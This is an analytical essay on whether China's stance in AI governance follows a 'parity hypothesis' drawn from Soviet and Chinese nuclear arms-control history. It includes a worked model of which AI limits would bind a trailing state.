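# China's engagement in AI governance while behind: a test of the parity hypothesis

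## China, the United States and the argument in outline

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Together they house about 90% of the world's frontier computing power, according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), so no other government has comparable power to regulate the technology. American companies have led, and since October 2022 Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to preserve that lead. Over roughly the same period, China has endorsed several international texts on AI, launched an international body of its own, and held intermittent talks with Washington. No agreement between the two countries limits how capable either side's AI may become.

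One explanation comes from the nuclear arms race. The Soviet Union trailed the United States in nuclear weapons for about two decades after 1945, and it agreed to cap its long-range missiles only in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. On this reading, a government that is behind does not agree to limits that would stop it from catching up. It is open to dispute whether China's conduct in AI follows the same pattern and whether being behind is the cause.

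### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, but the term has no settled technical definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions, some based on what a model can do and how much harm it could cause, others on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Companies at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul defined it by capability. So does *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sets no threshold for size or training because the frontier keeps moving. The choice of definition would matter in any agreement because the country that trains the largest models may not have the most capable ones, so a limit on training operations could fall on a different country than a limit on capability.

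Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the American company Nvidia designs roughly 90% of the graphics processors used for this work worldwide. Because chips are physical goods with few makers, a government can count them and block their sale, which it cannot do with ideas about how to train a model.

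What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numerical parameters that define how it behaves (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and customers use it through the owner's interface. Most Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. Publication is irreversible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and users can remove the safeguards from their copies. The same report estimated in early 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones.

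US export controls keep much of the best hardware out of China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the present effort to 2018, when Washington relied mostly on licence requirements for exports to individual firms such as Huawei. In October 2022 Washington widened the controls to whole classes of chips and chipmaking tools. The think tank CSIS, in *Where the Chips Fall*, describes a cascade in which the United States first blocked advanced chips, then the machinery and software for making them, then the components for that machinery. One stated purpose is to slow China's development of competitive capabilities.

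Washington has both loosened and tightened its chip controls. In August 2025 it let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier rules, in return for 15% of the proceeds. Licensing in January 2026 reopened a path for the stronger H200 (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). By November Washington was tightening again, with a new rule that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies (summarised by the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). These restrictions slow China's catch-up without its consent, so a Chinese negotiator has to treat an American proposal to limit AI as an addition to restrictions already in force.

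Declarations, dialogues and treaties commit governments to different degrees. In a political declaration, governments endorse common principles, but it has no legal force and usually nobody checks whether the signatories keep to it. A dialogue is a series of meetings at which officials exchange views, and it need not produce a text. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the current US–China talks to stay a "non-negotiated exchange of technical best practices". A treaty binds its parties in international law. A treaty that limited AI would also need a way to check compliance, such as inspections, or reports on data-centre activity to an international body like the one that monitors nuclear material. China and the United States have signed declarations and held dialogues, but they have no treaty with each other on AI.

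### Timeline

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, by Xiao, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing (2026), recounts the official contacts from Geneva to the Beijing summit. The list below adds the main events around those contacts, including changes in the export controls.

- 17 October 2023: Washington closes loopholes in its chip controls of the year before.
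- 18 October 2023: Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles for AI.
- 1 November 2023: China joins 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, at a summit in Britain.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental talks on AI, in Geneva.
- 16 November 2024: Joe Biden and Xi agree that humans, and not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.
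- 26 July 2025: At a conference in Shanghai, China proposes a world organisation for AI cooperation.
- August 2025: Washington approves sales of the H20 chip to China.
- 30 October 2025: Donald Trump and Xi agree in Busan, South Korea, to "work together" on AI.
- January 2026: New US licensing reopens a path for sales of the H200 chip.
- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visits Beijing, and the two leaders agree on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
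- 17 July 2026: Xi unveils the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members and without the United States.
- July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to help "pace" the industry, as Hajdari reports.
- September 2026: The two governments hold a first AI dialogue inside their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).
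- 25 September 2026: After a summit in Washington, the White House announces a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, which Berkowitz (2026) describes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- 19 November 2026: The new US rule on remote access to chips takes effect.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says afterwards that they agreed to keep humans in military decisions that use AI.
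- Mid-December 2026: Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in the year, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The coincidence of events on 19 November fairly represents the relationship between China and the United States. That day, China talked to the United States about shared risks, and the United States made it harder for China to catch up.

### The hypothesis and its premises

The parity hypothesis is the claim that a state behind in a strategic technology refuses limits that would slow its progress, and negotiates such limits only once it has roughly caught up with its rival.

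The trailing state is the one that is behind, and the leading state is its rival. A limit binds catch-up if it slows the trailing state in closing the gap or prevents it from doing so. A use limit restricts what a government or company may do with a technology but leaves them free to develop it. The hypothesis therefore predicts that China will take part in AI diplomacy selectively, accepting limits that do not bind catch-up and declining those that do.

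Tong Zhao, who studies nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, comes close to this view. He told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The magazine connects this scepticism with the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, which have left Chinese officials wary of deals that might slow the country's development or keep it permanently behind. This gives the hypothesis some support but also suggests a rival explanation. If the memory of those treaties is the real source of the wariness, parity may change less than the hypothesis predicts, because the memory would not disappear as soon as Chinese models caught up.

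The case for applying the hypothesis to China rests on five premises, and each is open to a different kind of counter-evidence.

1. Moscow, while behind in nuclear weapons, accepted only limits that left its build-up free. One Soviet signature from before rough parity, on a limit that held down the number or quality of Soviet weapons, would break this premise. The obvious candidate is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, since Moscow signed it while well behind.

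2. China is behind in AI. This would be false if Chinese developers matched the best American models and had comparable compute, but the two can come apart. Hajdari cites a Stanford University index on which the top Chinese model trailed by only 2.7% in March 2026. Bessent, by contrast, thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", as AsiaOne (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Anyone who defends the hypothesis has to say which of these counts as being level. Scores for public models may also flatter China, because American companies do not release everything they build. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too good at finding holes in cyber-defences for public release.

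3. What China has joined leaves its catch-up free. Here the wording of the texts mostly decides. A clause that capped training, compute or the release of models would count against the premise, and so would evidence that a Chinese company had delayed a model in order to comply. Even if the premise holds, it may not be worth much. A text that leaves every signatory free to develop what it likes reveals little about how China would respond to a limit with a real cost.

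4. China refuses limits that would slow its catch-up. If it accepted one, the premise would fall. A Chinese proposal for such a limit would be weaker counter-evidence, and The Economist reports that Chinese diplomats have in fact floated the idea of "pausing" AI development. How much that damages the premise depends on the terms they had in mind and on whether they meant it. (Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests that China's stated worries about AI safety are performative.) There is also a gap in the evidence to watch for: a refusal requires an offer. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If Washington has never proposed a limit that binds catch-up, China's failure to accept one is not a refusal.

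5. Being behind is the reason China refuses. This is the hardest premise to establish, since everything above it could be true and this could still be false. It would be in trouble if China turned down similar limits in technologies where it leads, or if China's position shifted while the gap stayed the same. American conduct is evidence here too. Trump's reluctance is the reluctance of a leading state, and if leading and trailing states both resist limits on development, a country's place in the race does not explain much about who resists.

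A leading state has to decide whether to offer terms now or later. If the hypothesis is right, an American offer that would keep China behind will fail, and for now Washington would do better with use limits and incident channels, or with some limit that still lets China catch up. But by the time China reaches parity, the leading state will have lost the advantage it might have traded, and the models on both sides will be more dangerous. Bessent regards the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, yet on the parity hypothesis every year that export controls keep China behind also delays the year in which China is ready to bargain. If China's reluctance comes instead from the controls themselves, or from distrust, Washington might get an agreement sooner by addressing either, while keeping much of its lead. Hajdari raises the possibility that a country closing the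 gap fast has little reason to agree to slow down. In that case China would be least willing just before it caught up, and an early offer might have better prospects than a late one. The timing may also depend on accidents. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist that, on the historical evidence, real momentum comes only after a tragic accident, and he pointed to the global standards that followed the chemical disaster at Bhopal and the meltdown at Chernobyl.

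## The parity hypothesis and the nuclear record of Moscow and Beijing

A government that is behind its rival in a weapon can have good reasons to refuse a limit on it, even if it fears an arms race as much as its rival does. The most obvious is that the limit may make its inferiority permanent. If both sides stop where they are, the leading state keeps its lead without having to spend more to maintain it. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) traces a decade of Chinese expert writing on nuclear weapons and finds that many Chinese strategists regard American calls for arms control as a trap to lock in US superiority.

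Compliance with a limit also has to be verified, and inspections can do more harm to the weaker side. A state with thousands of warheads loses little if a rival learns where some of them are, but a state with a few dozen may need to hide them to be able to retaliate. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher, 2019) describes how American officers in the 1990s gave their Chinese counterparts detailed briefings and hoped for the same in return. Chinese officials thought it too dangerous and embarrassing for a much weaker country to reveal as much. An agreement on AI could raise a similar problem, since inspectors counting chips in Chinese data centres might find smuggled ones.

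The trailing state also has little to trade. Hiim and Trøan report that estimates in 2021 put China's stockpile in the low 200s and America's at about 3,800 warheads. Even scrapping China's whole stockpile would not have matched an American cut of one-tenth.

Finally, a government that expects to be stronger in five years will get better terms by waiting, but one that expects to fall further behind has reason to sign early. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than Britain's or America's, partly because its navy minister expected to do worse in an unrestricted building race against the United States. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, applies similar reasoning to AI in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire thinks China will accept no meaningful constraint so long as it believes it can catch up, and proposes tightening export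 controls until the gap is so wide that Beijing would welcome even modest limits on American models. On that view, a hopeless gap would produce a bargain as surely as parity would, and sooner. The Soviet record does not settle whether this is right. Moscow was furthest behind in 1946, when it refused the most far-reaching limit it was ever offered, but Stalin's scientists expected to have a bomb within a few years.

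The strong version of the hypothesis holds that a trailing state accepts no limit on its ability to catch up until it has drawn roughly level, so accepting even one before then refutes it. The weak version holds that a trailing state accepts fewer of these limits than it would at parity, and only ones that require less sacrifice. The weak version is more plausible but much harder to test, because its defenders can always decide afterwards that any limit the state accepted must have required little sacrifice. One safeguard is to rely on what the state's own weapon designers and officers said about the sacrifice at the time, before the outcome was known.

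### The Soviet ledger

Premise 1 is that Moscow, while behind, accepted only limits that did not restrict its build-up. The table lists four proposals alongside each side's forces. All figures are rounded, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates.

| Date | Limit | US forces | Soviet forces | Effect on the Soviet build-up | Moscow's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1946 | Baruch Plan: international control of atomic energy | 9 bombs | none | would have prevented it | refused |
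| June–August 1963 | Hotline and Limited Test Ban Treaty | 28,000 warheads | 4,000 warheads | none from the hotline, little from the test ban | accepted |
| January 1964 | Freeze on long-range missiles and bombers | 800 long-range missiles on land | 200 long-range missiles on land | would have stopped it | refused |
| May 1972 | SALT I: freeze on missile launchers | 1,050 launchers on land, 26,000 warheads | 1,600 launchers on land, 14,000 warheads | stopped growth in land launchers, left warheads free | accepted |

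Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's atomic energy commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from the uranium mine onwards. Inspectors would have had free access, and no government could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. Moscow would therefore have had to abandon its bomb project while the Americans still had weapons, without ever gaining the knowledge the Americans already had. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered that the bombs should be destroyed first and controls set up afterwards. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

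The agreements of 1963 required Moscow to give up much less. The hotline was a teleprinter link between the two capitals. The Limited Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests, which the Soviet Union continued until 1990. It did prevent some useful experiments, such as high-altitude explosions that showed how radars and warheads would behave in a missile attack. American designers also had more experience with underground testing. But Moscow had carried out well over 100 tests in 1961 and 1962, including the largest man-made explosion in history, and American officials conceded that it led in very large warheads. A ban on testing them in the open air helped to preserve that lead. By 1972 the Soviet stockpile had more than tripled. The treaty probably limited the quality of some Soviet weapons, but it limited American ones as well, and there is little sign that it slowed the Soviet catch-up.

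Five months after the test ban, Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the number and characteristics of their long-range missiles and bombers. The United States had about four times as many land-based long-range missiles as the Soviet Union. Moscow dismissed the idea as inspection without disarmament.

SALT I, the result of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, was also a freeze, and this time Moscow signed. The interim agreement of May 1972 held each side to the missile launchers it already had or was building. The Soviet Union had more launchers by then, but it was still well behind in bombers and warheads. The United States had begun to put several warheads on a single missile, which the Soviet Union had yet to test. SALT I did not bar Moscow from copying the technique, and the Soviet stockpile roughly doubled by 1980. The agreement supposedly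 marks the arrival of parity, and a defender of the hypothesis can cite the launcher count as evidence that Moscow waited for it, but a sceptic can reply that Moscow signed while behind in warheads because the deal required little of it and left it free to catch up.

Other events may explain the timing better than parity does. McGuire, who has also worked on US–Russian arms control, points out that Washington and Moscow produced no substantive agreement before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and that the hotline and the test ban followed within nine months. McGuire thinks the crisis gave leaders on both sides a visceral sense of responsibility to prevent a catastrophe, and that no Chinese leader has had occasion to acquire one. This explains well why Moscow signed agreements in 1963, but not why it turned down the freeze only 15 months after the crisis, under the same leader.

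Moscow rejected the freeze proposed in 1964 but signed SALT I in 1972, and inspection might explain the difference. The freeze would have required inspectors in Soviet factories, whereas SALT I relied on satellites, which could count missile silos. But American satellites could already count silos in early 1967, when Washington proposed talks on missiles. Moscow did not agree to talks until the middle of 1968, as its missile force was approaching the American one in size. The timing fits the parity hypothesis somewhat better than the inspection explanation, though a delay of a year and a half is weak evidence for either.

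Moscow also had to consider its quarrel with China. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing three months before he signed SALT I in Moscow. Fear of an American–Chinese alignment gave Soviet leaders a reason to want some agreement with Washington, regardless of how many missiles each side had. The quarrel explains less about 1963, when the Kennedy administration considered military action to stop China from getting the bomb but Khrushchev, Gallagher notes, was not interested in cooperating with Washington against China.

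Premise 1 therefore holds up, although the test ban counts slightly against it. While it was behind, Moscow refused the two limits that would have stopped its build-up. But there are only four cases, and a crisis, a new technology and a new enemy all emerged in the same decade, so we cannot conclude from the record that parity changed Moscow's position.

### China's early refusals

China began as an even more hostile outsider. Gallagher writes that when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on a test ban in 1958, Beijing assumed that they wanted to preserve their monopoly. It had no seat at the United Nations from which to object. On 31 July 1963, a few days before the three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Chinese government denounced it as a fraud. China exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, according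 to a history of US–Chinese nuclear contacts by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

So far this fits the parity hypothesis. A ban on atmospheric tests would have been a far greater sacrifice for a country that had yet to test anything than for the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long series. China gave up atmospheric testing only in 1986, by which time it could test underground.

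The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 fits the parity hypothesis much less well. It allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all others. China had tested early enough to qualify as one of the five, and the treaty would not have capped its arsenal, yet it refused to join for more than two decades. Gallagher attributes the refusal to the two-tier structure, which Beijing regarded as discrimination against developing countries. A state concerned only with staying free to catch up would have had little reason to refuse, so resentment of the rules themselves must have influenced the decision.

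China was still far behind when it joined the NPT on 9 March 1992, but much else had changed. The United States had made membership a condition for carrying out a 1985 agreement on civilian nuclear trade, and Chinese industry wanted the technology. Washington and Moscow had also agreed to scrap a class of missiles and cut others deeply. In Gallagher's reading, these agreements convinced Chinese leaders that the superpowers were moving towards China's view that a small retaliatory force is enough. Gallagher argues that, in general, China cooperated when it thought others were adopting its ideas, and never because it had matched the United States in some capability. This directly challenges the parity hypothesis, but the NPT is a poor test of the two explanations because it constrained China's nuclear exports and did not limit its weapons.

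Most of what China signed also did little to constrain its nuclear forces. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, list the treaties on outer space, the seabed and Antarctica and the protocols of several nuclear-free zones, and judge that none really limited China's arsenal or how it deployed its weapons.

In 1982 China said that if the superpowers halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, it would stop too and join talks on further cuts. By 1988, Gill and Medeiros found, the condition had become "drastic" or "substantial" reductions, with no number given, and by 2000 it looked as if China might add demands about the quality of the weapons. Washington and Moscow have since cut their stockpiles by far more than half. China's condition became vaguer as the two powers moved closer to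 meeting it, which suggests that Beijing wanted to put off the talks. However, both powers also kept modernising their forces, which the 1982 offer had ruled out.

### The test ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. China was the second country to sign it, after the United States, on 24 September 1996, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. China's signature is the hardest case for the parity hypothesis, because China was far behind and the limit applied to its own weapons.

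Test counts roughly indicate how far behind China was. It had carried out 45 tests by the usual count, which Gill and Medeiros also use (Gallagher gives 46), compared with 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia, and 210 by France. Britain had also carried out only 45, but it received American data. A country that has carried out few tests has less data for judging whether a warhead with an altered core will work.

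China wanted new warhead designs. It was moving from liquid-fuelled missiles in silos to solid-fuelled ones on mobile launchers, which needed smaller and lighter warheads. It was also considering whether to put several warheads on one missile, as the other four nuclear powers had learned to do. According to Gallagher, experts from China's nuclear weapons laboratory and military believed that an early end to testing hurt China more than the others and would at least slow the development of new designs. Judged by their views, the test ban limited China's ability to catch up.

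In *Social States*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston (2007) uses cases like this one to explain why a rising power would cooperate against its material interests. He argues that contact with other diplomats changed Chinese officials. They copied the practices of the institutions they joined, became sensitive to praise and blame, and on some matters came to believe what they heard there. Johnston attributes China's cooperation on the test ban to this sensitivity to praise and blame. According to Ambrosetti's (2010) review of the book, the ban's disadvantages fell on the military, while the diplomats looked for compromises that would spare China condemnation and preserve its image as a responsible great power. The criticism that hurt most came from non-Western states after China's tests of 1993 to 1996.

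Johnston had earlier predicted, on the evidence available in late 1995, that China would help the talks along for the sake of its image but would not commit itself in 1996 if that stopped it from developing a more flexible nuclear force. This prediction, which was close to what the parity hypothesis would have predicted, was wrong. In the final year of the talks, China dropped its demand for a joint pledge against first use and its request for an exemption for "peaceful" explosions, and it gave ground on the rules for inspections.

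China was under unusually strong pressure to sign the test ban treaty. After France finished its tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended grant aid over a Chinese test in May 1995, Central Asian governments near the test site had protested, and most of the developing world wanted the treaty. *Coercive Engagement*, a chapter on American policy towards China, agrees that the ban set back the Chinese weapons programme but thinks that Chinese leaders signed because, after so many speeches in favour of disarmament and peaceful development, they could not be seen to block it. The chapter holds that Washington managed this without side payments or material coercion. Japan's aid complicates the wider account. Once China had signed, the two governments began to negotiate a new package of loans worth about $5.3 billion, and Japan later restored the grants.

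The main reply to Johnston is that China had gained enough time by delaying. Gill and Medeiros describe a dispute within the government, in which the armed forces and the weapons laboratories argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign and the foreign ministry argued that its international standing was at stake. During the dispute, China carried out six tests in the 25 months from June 1994 to July 1996, about twice its average rate, and some fell in July and August, outside its usual testing season. Its demand for peaceful explosions, whatever its other purposes, helped slow the talks. In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop after one more test, and shortly afterwards it abandoned its main objections to the treaty.

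China had also set the date itself. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* records that in October 1993 it declared that the treaty should be ready no later than 1996, which gave its weapons laboratories almost three years' notice. An opinion writer in The Japan Times (1999) had assumed at the time that China signed because it saw a technical breakthrough coming. Later evidence lends this some support. In 1999 the Chinese government said it had mastered the design of smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s, although it was rebutting an American charge that it had stolen the designs and so had strong reason to exaggerate. Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, cites a Chinese weapon designer who described one of the 1996 tests as a great leap towards smaller warheads. And Arnett, who reviewed the treaty for the Swedish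 peace institute SIPRI, thought that by then modernising missiles and other delivery systems mattered more than modernising warheads.

The reply shows that China gave up less by ending its tests, but it still gave up something. Gill and Medeiros report that the leadership overruled a military recommendation for further tests, which the military would have had no reason to make if the laboratories had finished everything they wanted to do. The treaty's terms made the decision easier, since it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, which has never happened, and any party may withdraw if its supreme interests are in danger. But China stopped testing at once and did not resume when India and Pakistan tested in 1998, when American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or when the US Senate voted the treaty down later that year.

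China's compliance with the ban since then is now in dispute. The US State Department says China secretly carried out an explosive test in 2020. ExchangeMonitor's *US intelligence* (2026) relays a CNN report in which people familiar with the intelligence connect the test with a push for "peer status" with Russia and the United States. China denies the charge, and the organisation that monitors the ban has not been able to confirm it.

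China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 contradicts the strong version of the hypothesis, at least as a general law about trailing states. This holds even if Johnston's account is wrong in some details. Ambrosetti reasonably objects that reputation and material power are hard to separate, since a government with a good name can turn it into resources. But this objection concerns only China's reasons for accepting the treaty's limits.

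The episode fits the weak version fairly well. China accepted the limit late, after a hurried series of tests, and remained free to build as many warheads and missiles as it liked. It also accepted under conditions that would be hard to reproduce. All five recognised nuclear powers were stopping tests together, and China was about to stand alone against a treaty that most poorer countries wanted. Blame seems to have had less effect when other countries also refused. China stayed out of the 1997 convention that banned anti-personnel landmines, and so did the United States. A private American offer to limit AI would put Beijing under none of the pressure it felt in 1996.

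### Warhead numbers

China has accepted no limit on the size of its arsenal and will not discuss one. In 2020 the Trump administration pressed it to join talks with Russia on a cap covering every warhead. The Japan Times (2020) reported that Beijing saw the invitation as insincere and as an attempt to shift the blame for the collapse of existing treaties. Beijing also distrusted it, the paper reported, because the strong could use arms control to undermine the security of the weak. That July Fu Cong, head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, told reporters that China would happily join the talks the next day if the United States were ready to come down to China's level.

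Fu may have meant only to embarrass Washington, which nobody expected to cut its stockpile by nine-tenths. But the remark states the logic of the parity hypothesis more clearly than Chinese officials usually do, by making equal forces a condition of taking part. It does not specify how the forces would become equal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* describes it as settled Chinese policy to consider no reductions until Russia and the United States have reduced their arsenals. Meanwhile, China has been narrowing the gap by enlarging its own. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* could reproduce the Pentagon's count of the present arsenal only by assuming that a significant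 number of China's new silos already have warheads assigned to them.

The United States and China have occasionally held nuclear talks that did not involve limits on weapons. Zhao (2024) recounts that, according to Biden's national security adviser, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2021 to look into discussing strategic stability. Officials did not meet until November 2023, and in July 2024 China suspended the consultations, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

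The suspension of the consultations, like China's long refusal to join the NPT, is hard for the parity hypothesis to explain. The consultations were not binding, so China did not need to end them to protect its effort to catch up. Beijing had behaved similarly in 1999, when it broke off military contacts after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade. Both times, it treated arms talks as a favour it could withdraw when Washington offended it over something else. Interpretations of China's conduct in AI talks have to allow for this, because China may cancel a meeting for reasons unrelated to AI.

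By May 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing, China had again ruled out any discussion of its warhead numbers, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). The commentary suggested that the two sides discuss the nuclear risks of AI instead, on which Biden and Xi made a joint statement in 2024. A University of Technology Sydney analysis (2025) of China's late-2025 white paper on arms control concludes that Beijing is mainly interested in equalising deterrence with the United States, and much less in arms control or disarmament.

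A larger arsenal might not be enough to bring China into arms control negotiations. Hiim and Trøan think an agreement on nuclear weapons alone is almost impossible unless it sets a very high ceiling. Chinese strategists worry at least as much about American missile defences, which could shoot down the few missiles that survived a first strike, precise conventional weapons and American superiority in space as they do about warhead numbers. If they are right to worry, China could match the American warhead count and still consider itself behind.

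Chinese military writers express the distrust most bluntly. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese text, describes arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers try to protect their advantages. Hiim and Trøan found the same outlook in much of what Chinese experts wrote over the following years, and it hardened after Trump withdrew from the intermediate-range missile treaty. One academic argued in the armed forces' newspaper that the withdrawal was entirely logical, since the United States keeps only the treaties that serve its interests. These are not the leadership's private views, and the leadership overruled the military in 1996. But the armed forces would be bound by any limit on military AI, and they are likely to have a say in it.

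Some of these writers have also studied the Soviet record and draw a different lesson from it. According to McGuire, leading strategists in the Chinese armed forces hold that Soviet concessions in arms control weakened Moscow's position and contributed to its decline. The largest of those concessions came well after 1972. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A Chinese planner who takes that view would see parity as the point at which Moscow began to make its mistakes, and would see no reason for China to become more willing to bargain once it reached parity.

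## Which limits bind a state that is behind

Whether a limit binds a trailing state depends on where each side stands when the limit takes effect and how fast each is advancing, rather than on the limit's form. Moscow refused a freeze on missiles while it was far behind, but signed one once it had caught up in launchers.

### The test

Each month the capability gap changes by the leading state's speed minus the trailing state's speed. A limit binds catch-up if it slows the trailing state by more than it slows the leading state, or if it fixes the gap above zero.

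The baseline is what would have happened without the limit, under the export controls already in force. The clause about fixing the gap covers the case in which both states move at the same speed. In that case, a freeze leaves the difference between their speeds at zero, but it removes any chance that the trailing state will speed up or the leading state will slow down.

### A worked example

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose China is 8 months of progress behind the United States and both countries gain one month of progress per month. A month of progress is the amount American developers now make in a month. According to the economist Gan (2026) in *Agreements Have a Clock*, 8 months is the top of the range that the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, assumes for a follower's lag.

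A use limit, such as a rule that humans must authorise any nuclear launch, doesn't change how fast either side advances, so the gap stays at 8. A freeze stops both sides at their present levels, which makes the gap of 8 permanent.

If both sides halve their speed, the gap also stays at 8, but China needs 16 months instead of 8 to reach today's American level. By the test, this limit does not bind catch-up, since China falls no further behind. But a government that wanted AI mainly for economic growth would still dislike the slowdown, and Chinese experts tend to see AI mainly as a means to growth, according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*. If China refused an equal slowdown, that would therefore be poor evidence for the parity hypothesis.

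A common ceiling is one maximum level for both sides, set above where either now stands. If it is set 6 months above the current American level, the United States reaches it after 6 months and stops, China reaches it after 14, and the gap falls to zero. Each month added to the ceiling delays parity by a month.

Unequal restraint is harder to spot because it can come from two policies that nobody negotiated together. Suppose the United States slows its AI development by a quarter for safety, while its chip controls cut China's speed by half. The American speed is then 0.75 and the Chinese speed 0.5. After a year, the gap has widened from 8 months to 11, although both sides have slowed.

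The table adds a China that is already moving faster than the United States, at 1.25 months per month.

| Limit | Equal speeds: gap after a year | Equal speeds: gap closes | Faster China: gap after a year | Faster China: gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a use limit | 8 | never | 5 | month 32 |
| Both halve their speed | 8 | never | 6.5 | month 64 |
| Freeze | 8 | never | 8 | never |
| US slows by a quarter, China by half | 11 | never | 9.5 | never |
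| Ceiling 6 months above the US level | 2 | month 14 | 0 | month 11 |

China has more to lose from limits if it is advancing faster than the leader. A freeze would stop it from reaching parity in 32 months, and an equal slowdown, which is harmless when both sides advance at the same speed, now binds. The ceiling still closes the gap much sooner than open competition would. But it also stops China from pulling ahead after month 32, so a government that expected to win might refuse even the ceiling.

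If China were advancing more slowly than the United States, a freeze would be better for it than a widening gap. The freeze would still count as binding because it would prevent China from ever catching up, but a pessimistic government might accept it, much as Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922.

### When the leader's progress leaks

The example treats the two speeds as independent, but in AI they are linked. Arbel and Tokson argue in Lawfare in May 2026 that a leader's acceleration often speeds up its competitors too, because knowledge leaks. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

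In Gan's model, a follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. A follower therefore takes longer than its lag to catch a leader that has stopped. If the lag is 8 months and catching up takes about 12, diffusion must supply 58% of the follower's initial progress. With those figures, the ceiling in the example would close the gap after about 18 months, not 14.

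Because of diffusion, the effect of a slowdown also depends on what is slowed. If both countries halved their own research while ideas kept leaking at the same rate, the gap in the example would shrink from 8 towards 4. If American companies stopped the leaks instead, only China would slow down. For a follower 6 months behind, Gan calculates that a 10% cut in diffusion and a 10% cut in its own research each add about 0.6 months to the time it needs to catch a halted leader. A clause against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could therefore bind China about as much as a clause on chips.

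A freeze on models may disadvantage the trailing state less than the arithmetic suggests if that state can keep collecting chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that broke the freeze while the leader's models stayed frozen would need 12 months to catch up at the outset, 8.6 months after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years. SALT I was somewhat similar because it did not limit warheads. A freeze that also covered chips would be much harder for China to accept.

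### What a trailing state should refuse

If the parity hypothesis is right, a state that is behind should refuse freezes and unequal restraint but welcome a common ceiling, provided it believes the leading state will stop there. The claim that China refuses limits that would keep it from catching up is therefore narrower than the claim that China refuses all limits. Any limit China accepts would refute the broader claim. The narrower one would be refuted only if China accepted something like a freeze, though it would be weakened if China rejected a ceiling it could verify. The "pause" that Chinese diplomats have floated would be consistent with the narrower claim if they meant that the United States should stop while China caught up.

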